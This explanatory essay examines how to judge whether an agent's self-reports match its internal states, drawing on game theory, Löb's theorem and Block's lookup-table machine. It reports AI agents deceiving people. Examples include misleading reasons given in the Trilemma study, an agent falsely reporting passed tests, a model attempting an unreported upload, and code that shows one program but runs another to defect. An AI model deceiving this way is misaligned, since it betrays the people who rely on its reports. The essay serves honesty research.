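# Representational Querying and Trust in Agents with Little Exploitable Structure

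## What it takes to trust an agent's account of itself

Representational querying means asking an agent many questions about its own beliefs, aims or plans, and checking the answers, to decide how far to rely on it. The agent may be a person, a program or an AI system. The practice matters most when the questioner knows of nothing that ties the agent's words to whatever will drive its actions. The subject has no settled name in the literature; philosophers treat parts of it under trust and lying, and computer scientists under honesty testing and the elicitation of latent knowledge (getting an AI system to report things it knows that its developers cannot see). *Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025) points out that even "honesty" lacks an agreed definition for AI systems, so the definitions here are working ones.

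A farmer has grain worth 4 coins to her and 10 to a miller, and they agree on a price of 7. If both keep the bargain, each gains 3. But she must deliver today and he pays next month. If he never pays, she loses 4 and he gains 10. He says, "I will pay." In *Leviathan*, the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes described this kind of arrangement, in which one party delivers and leaves the other to perform later, "and in the meantime be trusted". He thought that without a power to punish default, whoever goes first has no assurance, because "the bonds of words are too weak" to restrain ambition, avarice and anger. His remedy penalizes default without changing the miller's character. If the farmer has no court to go to, she has to find out something about the miller himself.

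If she puts the chance of payment at q, delivering earns her 3q − 4(1 − q) on average, so she expects to gain whenever q exceeds 4/7, or about 57%.

The miller's actual plan is his *internal state*, which is whatever inside an agent determines how it will act, such as a belief, an aim or a plan. "I will pay" is an *expressed representation*, which is anything the agent shows or says about that state. If he plans to keep the coins, there is a *representational gap*, a difference between the expressed representation and the internal state. The *gap rate* is the share of relevant situations in which such a gap exists. A *query* is a question or test situation that the questioner puts to the agent and whose answer she then compares with something. Both "whom did you last buy from?" and a small trial delivery are queries. *Exploitable structure* is a regularity, known to the questioner, that lets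 her determine many further facts about the agent from a few observations of it. Hobbes's punishing power supplies some of this structure, because a farmer who knows that the magistrate jails every defaulter can predict what most millers will do without questioning any of them.

*Trust* means relying on an agent while checking it less than one could. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes trust as lowering the barrier of monitoring, checking and questioning. Someone who must cross a muddy field full of gopher holes, and tests every step, relies on the ground without trusting it. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) likewise measures trust in repeated games as reduced monitoring. *Trust Modelling and Verification Using Event-B* (Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah, 2023) uses the word differently: one agent trusts another with a task only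 if it can verify that the other is able and committed to do it, so checking produces trust. The definition by reduced checking is more useful here because it leaves room to ask whether the trust is warranted. Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah also use an agent's publicly announced commitments as a proxy for its intentions, which is reasonable in the cooperative setting they assume, but the farmer cannot take for granted that the two match.

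### Gaps, mistakes, changes of mind and self-ignorance

Suppose the month passes and no payment arrives. That alone does not show that the miller's promise hid anything.

He may have believed that his strongbox held enough when a thief had already emptied it. His words matched his belief, and the belief was wrong about the world. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in AI models, keeps the two matters apart by comparing statements with beliefs to measure honesty, and beliefs with the facts to measure accuracy. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give exact definitions. An answer to a question about some variable Y is truthful if it states Y's actual value. It is honest if it states the value that the agent itself finds most probable: the answer y is honest when

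Pr(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | o) for every alternative y′,

where Pr is the agent's own probability and o is what it observes. Truth and honesty can come apart in the other direction too. A miller who thinks he is ruined, claims to be solvent, and has unknowingly inherited a fortune that morning has told the truth, and there is still a gap. (The definition is lenient about confidence. With two possible answers, a miller who is 51% sure that the money will be there may honestly say that it will.)

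Telling whether an agent's false report is a mistake or a mismatch with its internal state takes evidence about that state as well as about the facts. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that reports that all its software tests passed, although the log records a failure. The log shows that the report is false, but with the log alone, the paper's verdict on honesty is "inconclusive". If the agent's reasoning just before the report also states that a test failed, and nothing shows a later revision, the paper classifies the report as an "honesty bug".

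The miller may also have meant to pay when he made the promise and changed his mind a week later. His promise then matched his intention at the time, though the farmer loses just as much money. Xiao and colleagues therefore compare a claim with the judgment the system holds when it makes the claim, after any earlier revisions.

The miller may also not know his own plans. Psychologists have good evidence that people often do not. Von Eckhardt (2017), in *Introspection, psychology of*, reports Nisbett and Wilson's argument that people who explain what caused their responses are applying an implicit common-sense theory rather than introspecting. The encyclopedia entry *self knowledge* describes people who fabricate explanations of their own decisions with no intent to deceive and come to believe them, although it adds that many philosophers see no reason here to give up on self-knowledge altogether.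 This kind of ignorance can cause a gap even when the miller is sincere, as when he says "I always pay" but his habits ensure that he won't. If he happens to guess correctly about himself, there is no gap. Pressing a sincere miller to be candid won't help the farmer, since the miller has no better account to give.

So only some gaps are lies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement to another person that one believes is false, intending that person to believe it. *Lying and Deception* reports that several philosophers have argued that the intention to deceive is unnecessary. The self-ignorant miller does not lie on either view, because he believes what he says.

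An agent can misrepresent its reasons without saying anything false. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) had AI agents staff two tasks on behalf of employees in a simulated company. The agents of two employees, Alice and Carol, could learn from private messages that their employee refused to work with a colleague, Bob, after repeated harassment. One of the two women had to work with him, the messages were confidential, and another agent kept asking for "the actual obstacle". Nobody told the agents to deceive. Across seven open-weight models, 135 of 140 agents tried to keep their employee away from Bob. Of those, 107 either made false claims about skills and schedules or presented a true consideration as if it were the deciding reason. An agent that does only the latter tells no lie in the traditional sense, but the reason it gives differs from the reason it acts on. The experimenters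 deliberately left the agents no alternatives except revealing the secret, refusing to explain or giving in, so 107 in 135 is a poor guide to how often agents mislead people in ordinary work. The result does show that a definition of dishonesty limited to explicit false claims, such as that of Xiao and colleagues, would miss part of what a questioner needs to know.

### What an answer can be compared with

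The farmer can compare the miller's answer with his other answers, his later actions, or, if she can read it, his internal state.

A *consistency check* compares an agent's answers with one another. If the miller says on Monday that he has never bought on credit and on Thursday names a creditor, at least one of the answers fails to report his state, unless he remembered something in between. Xiao and colleagues propose checking AI systems the same way, by specifying in advance which answers should agree and then varying the wording of a question or the pressure around it. They treat a mismatch only as possible dishonesty, since the system may have legitimately revised its judgment. Agreement is even weaker evidence of honesty, because a miller with a well-rehearsed story can lie without contradicting himself.

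An agent's later acts show what its state led it to do in the situations that came up. They can expose a false promise even if the agent's promises were consistent, but they don't show what it would do in other situations, and they often come after the grain is gone.

Reading an agent's internals can reveal the state before it leads to an act, if the questioner can interpret them. One tool for neural networks is a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read a property from the network's internal activity. But a probe may pick up a property that plays no part in what the network does. The reasoning text that many language models write before they answer is easier to consult, but it is itself something the agent expresses. Xiao and colleagues cite a report by the AI company Cohere in which a model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, attempted an upload to an outside destination while its reasoning text described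 replying without any tools. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) considers honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model takes to be true. That seems too strict as a general rule, since the farmer cannot see the miller's thoughts but still learns something from whether he pays.

### The central argument

The case for asking many questions runs as follows.

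1. An agent's statements about itself can come apart from the states that drive it.
2. If the questioner knows of no structure that links the agent's answers, one sound answer tells her little about the next.
3. Her confidence must therefore come from many answers.
4. Many answers rule out a gap only if the queries cover the relevant situations, she compares the answers with more than other answers, the agent treats queries as it treats real cases, and its state does not change afterwards.

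An agent's statements about itself can differ from its actual states, and Friedl and colleagues prove that training may not fix this in AI systems. Suppose that developers reward an agent for answers its evaluators judge correct, that the evaluators would make mistakes in some situations outside training, and that the training method does not favour one equally capable agent over another. Training may then produce an agent that gives whatever answer the evaluators would accept, even if every evaluation during training was correct. The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how likely it is. Training methods that use the agent's internals as well as its behaviour might still avoid the problem, since the theorem does not cover them.

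If nothing connects an agent's answers, a hundred sound ones leave the next question open. Many answers can still help if the questioner chooses situations at random from all the relevant ones. Suppose she draws n situations this way and detects every gap she meets. If the gap rate is g, the chance that she finds none is (1 − g)ⁿ. With a gap rate of 1%, she would find no gaps in a hundred queries 37% of the time, and in three hundred about 5% of the time. The calculation assumes nothing about how the agent works inside, so she can use it even when she knows of no structure.

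The number of queries needed depends on the stakes. The farmer breaks even with a miller who cheats in 3 trades out of 7, and such a miller would pass a full check of six randomly chosen trades only about 3.5% of the time. If one default cost her 300 times what a good trade earned, she would need to check about a thousand trades for the same assurance. The 3.5% is the chance that a bad miller passes, while the chance that a miller who passed is bad also depends on how common bad millers are. Clean samples lower the plausible gap rate, but she could bring it to zero only by checking every relevant situation.

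These calculations depend on the four conditions, and coverage fails more easily than one might expect. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives an example in which an AI system chooses between two treatments, and observers know exactly how each turns out among ordinary patients. The system then has to treat patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure fixed. Two internal models fit every past observation equally well. Under one, the system expects the first treatment to succeed in 20% of the new patients and the second in 80%. Under the other, it expects 80% and 40%, so it prefers the opposite treatment. The observers cannot determine which model the system has from data on ordinary patients, however much they collect. They can sometimes rule out a choice in a new situation, more easily if that situation was already common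 in what they observed.

Checking an agent's answers only against its other answers will not catch any agent whose false story is coherent. Taraz and colleagues could identify false claims about schedules because they had written the calendars themselves and could check the claims against them.

An agent may also treat a query differently from a real case. A miller who recognises a trial delivery has reason to pay for it promptly and default on the large one that follows. Perret and colleagues include such a strategy in their games. It cooperates until it meets its partner's threshold for trust and defects from then on. The agents that Taraz and colleagues studied often remarked in their reasoning that they might be in a test, but this does not show that they would have acted differently outside one.

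Even a faithful answer goes out of date. Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah give the example of a delivery vehicle that has a good history but a low battery today. Xiao and colleagues want testers to repeat honesty tests whenever developers update a model or the software around it. Asking more queries of the same kind fixes none of these four failures. For example, if a miller can spot a trial delivery, we learn little more from a thousand trials than from ten.

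### Structure depends on who is asking

"Little exploitable structure" describes a relation between an agent and a particular questioner, not the agent alone. Even if the agent is orderly inside, a regularity that the questioner doesn't know about doesn't reduce the number of questions she has to ask.

Friedl and colleagues make a parallel point about hidden facts, which they define relative to whoever is asking. Their example is Neptune. Astronomers used the theory of gravity and irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate the position of a planet that nobody had identified, and in September 1846 Johann Galle found it with a telescope about one degree from the predicted position. A few observations were enough to locate the planet because the astronomers knew the rule that connected them. Someone with the same measurements but no theory of gravity would have had only a list of small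 discrepancies.

A questioner needs to be able to interpret the data as well as access it. In another of their examples, a drone streams its camera and laser-ranging signals to a human operator. The operator cannot interpret the laser readings, so the drone may judge the shape and distance of nearby objects far better than she can, even though both receive the same signals. Questioners also differ in how well they can read a face or a program's source code, so one may need only a single look where another may have to ask the same agent a thousand questions.

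## Agents that need few questions: readable faces and readable programs

If the farmer could tell from the miller's face whether he keeps his bargains, she would not need to question him. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier worked out how reliable such a reading would have to be. He compares two dispositions. A *straightforward maximizer* cheats whenever cheating pays. A *constrained maximizer* keeps a mutually beneficial bargain with anyone she takes to be another constrained maximizer, even if she could gain by breaking it, and does not cooperate with anyone else. Gauthier calls people *translucent* if others can tell their disposition better than by guessing, but without certainty.

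The test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose, each without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. With one common set of payoffs, a player wins these amounts in dollars:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 2 | 0 |
| **Player defects** | 3 | 1 |

Each player starts with $1. Cooperating costs a player $1 and gives her partner $2, whatever the partner does. Each player therefore does better by defecting, but if both defect, they end up with $1 each instead of the $2 each they would have had if both had cooperated.

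Suppose a share r of the population are constrained maximizers. A constrained maximizer recognises another with probability h (a hit) and mistakes a straightforward maximizer for a constrained one with probability f (a false alarm). Everyone's baseline payoff is the $1 from mutual defection.

- When a constrained maximizer meets another, each cooperates with probability h, so on average she receives 2h and pays h. When she meets a straightforward maximizer, she loses f on average. Her expected winnings are 1 + rh − (1 − r)f.
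- A straightforward maximizer never pays the $1, and he collects $2 whenever a constrained maximizer misreads him. His expected winnings are 1 + 2rf.

The constrained maximizer does better when rh − (1 − r)f > 2rf, which rearranges to

h / f > 1 + 1/r.

(Gauthier treats mutual recognition as a single event, but with these payoffs the threshold comes out the same.)

If half the population are constrained maximizers, h must be more than three times f, so someone who recognises 90% of her own kind must misread fewer than 30% of the cheats. If only one person in ten is a constrained maximizer, h must be more than 11 times f. At these stakes, a ratio below 2 is never enough, however common constrained maximizers are. If cooperating still cost $1 but gave the partner $10, a ratio just over 1.2 would be enough in the evenly divided population.

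With perfectly transparent agents, f is zero, and a constrained maximizer does better than a straightforward one as long as there are other constrained maximizers to meet. *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* (Sobel, 2020) describes Gauthier's treatment of this case as a competition between two arguments, one for each disposition. Gauthier rejects the argument for straightforward maximization, which relies on the fact that defecting gives a better outcome whatever the partner does. That comparison holds the partner's choice fixed, but a partner who can see an agent's disposition will base his choice on it.

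Once her partner has committed himself, a constrained maximizer would gain by dropping her disposition. Reading her disposition is therefore useful only if she can't drop it at will, and Gauthier does not supply a mechanism that would prevent her.

### Emotions as commitments

The economist Robert Frank proposed such a mechanism in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). According to the summary in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012), guilt can stop a person from cheating when a dispassionate calculation favours it, and anger can make him punish a cheat even when doing so leaves him worse off. A miller who would feel wretched after defaulting has a reason to pay even where there is no court.

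He gains from this reason only if others can see it. Frank argues that the emotions that make people keep bargains also produce expressions that are hard to fake. *Are there nonverbal cues to commitment?* (Brown, Palameta and Moore, 2003) found some support for this. Smiling was a consistent cue to altruism, and altruists showed more of the expressions that people do not fully control, such as those involving the muscle around the eye.

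Frank's proposal is one of several signalling accounts of trust, which explain why a cue stays informative when dishonest agents would like to copy it. Chandrasekharan (2002), who applies such an account to software agents, draws on the biologist Amotz Zahavi's theory that a signal's cost helps keep it reliable, provided the cost is higher for those who would send it falsely. But Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, point out that any mutation that let defectors produce the signal at as low a cost as cooperators would eventually spread. They think an arms race between deceptive signallers and sceptical observers could still sustain frequent cooperation with occasional exploitation. Observers may not keep up, however, because, as *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games* notes, the defector's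 higher payoff might favour investment in cheating over investment in detecting it.

### How well people read each other

In 1993, Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested how well people can read each other. They put 99 students into groups of three strangers and let each group talk for 30 minutes. The students knew they would then play a Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs in the table above, and they could make promises that nobody would enforce. Each student then played against the other two and predicted what each of them would do. Anyone who planned to defect therefore had a reason to seem cooperative, but the students still predicted better than chance.

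Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three similar experiments and pooled the results with those of the original and two earlier replications. Across the six studies, the odds that a player predicted cooperation were 2.19 times as high when the partner went on to cooperate as when the partner defected (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57). The analysis excluded players who announced that they would defect, since their partners always believed them. The results varied considerably, and one of the three new experiments found no accuracy, with an odds ratio of 0.90, while another gave 4.0.

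An odds ratio of 2.19 means that players tell cooperators from defectors better than chance, but less reliably than it may sound. If they take half of the defectors for cooperators, they recognise about 69% of the cooperators, which makes h/f about 1.4. That is too low for Gauthier's constrained maximizers at the payoffs in the table, however many of them there are. It would be enough in an evenly divided population if cooperation gave the partner ten times what the cooperator gave up. The comparison is rough, because a choice in the laboratory need not reveal a fixed disposition, and some players may defect only because they distrust this partner.

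When Manson and colleagues did not announce the game in advance, accuracy fell to chance. They had 105 students chat in groups of three for ten minutes and only then told them about a Prisoner's Dilemma, with stakes three times those in the table. The students guessed 109 of 206 decisions correctly, against 108.1 expected by chance. Always guessing "cooperate" would have been right more often, since 66% of the decisions were cooperative. Of the students' guesses, 87% matched what the guesser had just done to that partner. Four gestures that an earlier study had linked to selfish play (crossing the arms, leaning back, and touching the hands or face) did not predict defection either. Yet more than 90% of the students treated both partners alike, a regularity that a better observer might have used.

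Manson and colleagues suggest that announcing the game matters because players can then discuss their choices in advance, which turns the detection of defectors into the detection of liars. A player can ask "will you cooperate?" and watch her partner answer, whereas small talk contains no such query. Conversation length can't be the whole explanation, because one of the replications that Sparks and colleagues reanalysed also allowed only ten minutes and had an odds ratio of 2.58. The lie-detection explanation is plausible but unproven, and two other studies found some accuracy after conversations with no game announced, though one of them found it only among people who scored high on general trust.

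### Emotional cues from machines

Frank's argument depends on a connection between feeling and expression in people. In *Emotional Cues and Misplaced Trust in Artificial Agents*, Masotti argues that current AI systems show emotional expressions without this connection to feeling, and he calls the result the "Emotions-Trustworthiness Gap". People infer that someone who shows compassion will try to help, and that someone who shows guilt won't repeat the offence. These inferences are mostly sound among humans. Some people fake emotions, but Masotti argues that they must be a minority, since otherwise nobody would trust others on this basis.

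In his main example, a man named Alan tells a chatbot about his struggles. The chatbot replies that it hurts to hear this and that it will be there when he needs it, while its avatar smiles. From a friend, those words would be fair evidence of future support. But the company that runs the chatbot can alter it or shut it down at any time. Users of Replika, a companion app, reported great distress when its owner removed some features.

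In the earlier calculation, a chatbot that apologises in the same way whether or not it will repeat the mistake has h equal to f, so the apology carries no information. People may respond to it anyway. Masotti cites experiments in which people were overly polite when they gave a computer feedback on its performance, even though they denied that computers have feelings. In another study, researchers spent half an hour showing children that a robot called Cog was a long list of instructions, and within minutes the children were again treating it as a playmate. Masotti therefore doubts that regular reminders ("your companion does not feel anything") would do much to change how people respond. Punishment raises a similar problem. Chandrasekharan observes that prison and ostracism deter people because these punishments feel bad, so threatening a robot with them would not work.

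Masotti also argues that most current AI systems fail the conditions that leading philosophical accounts set for trustworthiness, such as acting from the right motives or sharing the user's values. A user who only wants to know how much to check a system can set this argument aside and ask whether its warm words predict helpful conduct. Masotti assumes more about that question than he shows. Training might produce supportive language and supportive behaviour together, so that the language would be some evidence of the behaviour, and researchers could measure how strong that evidence is.

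Developers could also create the connection on purpose, by programming an agent so that its displays of emotion always match its behaviour. Masotti finds two obstacles to this: emotional cues mean different things in different cultures, and the owner can still change the agent later. A user also can't tell a matched agent from an unmatched one by its displays, so she needs some other guarantee, and for a program the obvious place to look is the source code.

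### Programs that prove they will cooperate

Suppose each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma submits a program to play for her, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by changing only her own program. Cooperation is possible in equilibrium if both players submit a program that cooperates when the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Each player then earns $2. A player who submits anything else meets defection and earns at most $1, so neither has a reason to switch. But renaming one variable in either copy is enough to end the cooperation.

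A more flexible program could simulate its opponent and copy the result. When two such programs meet, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. (Making each simulated program cooperate outright with some small probability ends the regress, at the cost of occasional exploitation.)

Searching for a proof avoids the regress. A program called FairBot looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's cooperation depends on a proof about the other's. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb about formal systems that can express arithmetic and reason about their own proofs. If such a system proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P. The argument for two FairBots, with □P meaning "P is provable", runs as follows.

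1. Let A be "the first program cooperates" and B be "the second program cooperates". From the code, A is true exactly when □B is, and B is true exactly when □A is.
2. Let P be "both cooperate", and suppose □P.
3. A proof of P yields a proof of A and a proof of B, so □A and □B.
4. By step 1, both programs cooperate, which is P.
5. Steps 2 to 4 use only the code and elementary facts about proofs, so the system can carry them out itself. It therefore proves □P → P.
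6. By Löb's theorem it proves P. Each program's search finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". If L is provable, the system can prove both "if L is provable, then P" and "L is provable", and therefore P. The theorem assumes that if P is provable, then P is true, so if L is provable, P is true. This conclusion is equivalent to L, so the system has proved L. L is therefore provable, and P follows.

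FairBot is safe as long as the formal system proves nothing false, because it cooperates only when it has a proof that its partner will. If its partner always defects, FairBot finds no such proof and defects. It can also cooperate with programs whose text differs from its own. *Proof of Collusion*, an informal essay on cooperation between AI systems, says that the two agents need legible, trustworthy source code and access to each other's code, but stresses that they need not share an architecture or goals.

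A real program has to stop searching for a proof at some point. Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for searches with a length limit, and the essay concludes from this that cooperation survives "muddy", error-prone and probabilistic reasoning. That conclusion is too strong, because limiting the length of exact proofs is different from being uncertain whether each step is right.

With such a proof, a questioner doesn't need to sample the agent's behaviour, because the proof covers every situation in the proven statement, including ones that nobody has tried. But she needs code that she can analyse. *Proof of Collusion* warns that an AI system could give itself backdoors that are practically impossible to find, and formal verification of neural networks is still immature. FairBot defects unless it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate, so it also defects against programs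 that would have cooperated but are too complicated to analyse.

### Which program is running?

Nisan Stiennon raises a more basic objection in a comment on the essay. An AI system could write a program that cooperates if and only if its partner does, present it to the partner as its own source code, wait for the partner to cooperate, and then defect. Every proof about the displayed program would be correct, but the decision to defect would come from a different program. The displayed code is an expressed representation, while the running code is part of the internal state, and analyzing the displayed code cannot reveal the representational gap between them.

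Evidence of which code a machine runs has to come from its hardware. Stiennon suggests combining secure enclaves (protected parts of a processor that can certify what they run), secure boot (which blocks unapproved software at start-up), audits of chip factories and checkable proofs about chip designs. The partner then relies on the people who make and inspect the chips, which may be an improvement because they might have less to gain from this particular deception.

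Inspectors could also read the machine's memory while it works, or compare its logs with its behaviour. This can show that the promised program is running, but they also need to know that nothing else is. One proposal is to use up the machine's spare capacity. If a machine can do 100 units of work per second and the promised program needs 60, the inspectors demand solutions to puzzles that take the other 40 and are easy to check. But if the machine can really do 150, its owner has 50 units left for something secret. A faster way to solve the puzzles would also leave the owner spare capacity, and the test would not detect a second machine elsewhere.

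The two parties could instead build a successor together. They negotiate a compromise between their aims and design an agent to pursue it. They build the agent on neutral ground, where both can watch every step, and then hand their resources over to it. Neither has to expose its own code or verify the other's, because each checks an agent that it helped to make.

The two parties would still have to agree on a design for the shared agent, and either could hold back resources or secretly build another agent to work against it. The handover also brings back Hobbes's problem, since whoever transfers its resources first depends on the other to follow. Transferring them in small instalments limits the loss at each step, but each party still needs a way to find out how much the other has kept.

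## A machine that answers from a list

A questioner who can read FairBot's code doesn't need to question it, because a short text determines what it does in every situation. But a program can also consist only of stored replies that its programmers wrote one at a time, so checking one reply gives no information about the others.

The philosopher Ned Block described such a machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He was criticizing the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person for a fixed period, say an hour. The machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. One natural reading of the test equates intelligence with the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever a judge might type. Block's machine has this capacity but, he argues, no intelligence at all.

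1. English has finitely many words, so there are only finitely many strings of sentences that someone could type in an hour.
2. A very large team of programmers records every string that reads as a conversation in which each even-numbered sentence is a sensible reply. To make the replies convincing, they imagine one particular person giving them, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.
3. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the recorded strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
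4. The judge types C. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It goes on like this until the hour is up.

Block says that this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every clever thing it types. A long enough list would pass a test of any length the judge fixes in advance. Block also extends the argument from typing to action. If a robot's senses can deliver only finitely many signals, programmers could in principle list an action for every possible sequence of signals.

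Suppose the farmer trades with such a robot instead of with the miller, and asks whether it will pay next month. It replies, "Of course, dear, I have never owed anyone a penny." This reply doesn't come from any intention to pay. The programmers wrote whole conversations, so the robot also passes any consistency check that fits into the hour.

Block concludes that the machine lacks intelligence, but a machine without intelligence can still be reliable. If the list pairs every promise with a later payment, the farmer gets her coins. Her problem is that the entries are independent, so a list that leaves out the payment in one situation is as easy to write as a list that always includes it.

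### Counting the queries

Suppose twenty yes-or-no facts describe the robot's situation when payment is due, such as whether the harvest was good, whether the magistrate is in town, and whether the farmer has told anyone about the debt. That makes 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible situations. The robot promises to pay in all of them, and its list has a separate entry for each one, either "pay" or "keep the coins". The farmer can stage any situation and watch what the robot does. We assume for now that it acts the same way in staged situations as in real ones.

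Each query reveals one entry. After 1,048,575 queries without a default, two lists still fit everything the farmer has seen, differing only in the one situation she has not staged, so she has to stage every situation to be certain that there is no gap.

Settling for a 95% chance of finding a single gap saves her very little. If she stages m different situations at random, the chance that they include the one with the gap is m/1,048,576. For this to reach 95%, m must be at least 0.95 × 1,048,576 = 996,147.2, so she needs 996,148 queries.

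She needs far fewer queries to find out how common gaps are. By the earlier formula, (1 − g)ⁿ, a robot with a gap rate of 1 in 1,000 or more gets through n independent random queries with probability at most 0.999ⁿ. She wants this to be no more than 5%:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2.

If she makes 2,995 random queries and sees no default, she can be 95% confident that the gap rate is below 1 in 1,000. This means a robot with a gap rate of 1 in 1,000 or more would have failed the test at least 95% of the time. The total number of situations doesn't appear in the calculation, so 2,995 queries would be enough even for a list with a billion entries.

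The calculation doesn't require the robot to have any structure, because the randomness comes from the farmer's sampling. The programmers can put the gaps anywhere. As long as they fix the list before she draws her sample, each gap is as likely to turn up as any other entry.

But a gap rate just under 1 in 1,000 still allows the robot 1,048 gaps among the 1,048,576 situations. If it has only one, 2,995 random queries have about a 0.3% chance of finding it. This hardly matters in ordinary trades, where a gap rate of 1 in 1,000 lowers the farmer's average earnings from 3 coins a trade to 2.993. It matters a great deal if, in one situation, the robot holds the whole village's grain and a default would mean famine. The farmer could test that situation directly if she knew which one it was and could stage it. But she can't hand over the village's entire harvest as an experiment, and the robot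 may notice if she uses sacks of sand instead.

### How a known rule cuts the number

Now suppose the farmer ranks the 1,048,576 situations from least to most tempting and knows that the miller keeps his promise exactly when the temptation is below some threshold.

If he admits that he starts defaulting at rank 700,000, she can check this with two queries. She stages situation 699,999 to see whether he pays and situation 700,000 to see whether he defaults. If he does both, the rule determines what he does everywhere else.

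If he won't give his threshold, she stages a situation in the middle of the ranking. If he pays, the threshold is higher, and if he defaults, it is at that rank or lower. Either result eliminates about half of the possible thresholds, and she repeats the test on the rest. There are 1,048,577 possible thresholds, including those of a miller who always pays and a miller who never does. Twenty queries can distinguish at most 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 cases, which is one too few, so she may need a 21st, but never more.

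Structure is exploitable when one answer rules out many possibilities at once. The threshold rule allows this, and having few possible millers would not be enough without it. Suppose the farmer knows instead that the miller either always pays or defaults in exactly one situation. This also leaves 1,048,577 possible millers, one who always pays and one for each possible exception. When she stages a situation and he pays, she eliminates only the miller who would have defaulted there. In the worst case she needs 1,048,576 queries, compared with 21 under the threshold rule.

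The farmer also has to be right about the rule. If the miller follows it except in one situation far from his threshold, her 21 queries will probably find the threshold and miss the exception. She could test the rule on random situations, but 2,995 results that fit it would only show, with 95% confidence, that exceptions make up less than 1 in 1,000 cases. She could have had the same assurance without the rule. For more assurance, she needs another basis for believing the rule, such as knowing how the agent was built or what forces its answers to obey an algebraic relation.

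### Shieber's reply: the list would not fit

Block himself raises the obvious objection to his machine, which is its size. He estimates that there are 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words and makes the admittedly arbitrary assumption that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 such sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means. That is a fair reply to the philosophers he has in mind, but the farmer is dealing with an actual machine and can ignore machines that could not exist.

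In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Stuart Shieber (2007) uses the size of the list to show that a short conversation can rule out a machine that answers from it. In an *interactive proof*, one party convinces another of a claim by answering randomly chosen questions, and the chance of error shrinks with each question. Suppose a man claims that two large networks of points and lines have different shapes, and the woman he wants to convince cannot check this herself. She secretly picks one at random, rearranges its points and asks him which it was. He can always tell her if the shapes differ, but if they are the same he can only guess, so his chance of answering 20 rounds correctly is 1 in 2²⁰, or less than one in a million.

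Shieber applies the same idea to conversation. Suppose a machine can reply sensibly in at most half of all possible conversations. If a judge draws k conversations at random, the chance that the machine does well in more than 75% of them is below e^(−k/16). With 100 conversations this is about 1 in 500, and with 1,000 it is about 1 in 10²⁷. (For 300, Shieber gives 1 in 10¹⁰, but his formula gives about 1 in 140 million. The exact probability is far smaller than either figure, so his argument still holds.) A judge who sees the machine do well in more than 75% of her conversations can therefore infer that it could also handle a large share of those she hasn't held.

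This matters because a list that only had to cover the questions actually asked would be short, growing in proportion to the length of the test. But a list that covers half of everything the judge *might* have asked grows exponentially with that length. English carries about one bit of information per character, so there are roughly 2ᴸ passages of L characters. A list that handles half of them needs 2ᴸ⁻¹ entries, and each extra character doubles that number.

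Shieber then asks how large a list the universe could hold. He takes the smallest region that could store one bit to be about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, which allows 10¹⁰⁵ bits per cubic metre. The part of the universe that could affect any given place has a volume of less than 10⁷⁹ cubic metres, so it could hold at most 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he raises to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe. A list reaches this size once it covers conversations of about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute at 200 words a minute.

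The result hardly depends on the physics, because the critical length grows only with the logarithm of the storage available. If the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the test would still need only about 4,000 characters, or 800 words, which takes less than five minutes. Under the more recent *holographic principle*, a region's surface area limits the information it can hold, which lowers the estimate to about 10¹²⁰ bits and the critical length to about 400 characters. Block had suggested that if matter were infinitely divisible, his machine's tapes might fit inside a human head. Shieber answers that the holographic limit holds however finely matter divides.

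The weaker part of the argument is the calculation's assumption that the judge draws her questions uniformly from everything that anyone could say. People ask predictable things, and a list that covers only those could be much shorter. Block similarly suggests that most people would get bored or confused during a long test, so a machine that only has to do as well as they do might combine a modest list with a few tricks, like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's early program that imitated a psychiatrist. That program had about two hundred lines and worked mainly by looking for key words. If someone typed a sentence containing "father", it might reply, "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

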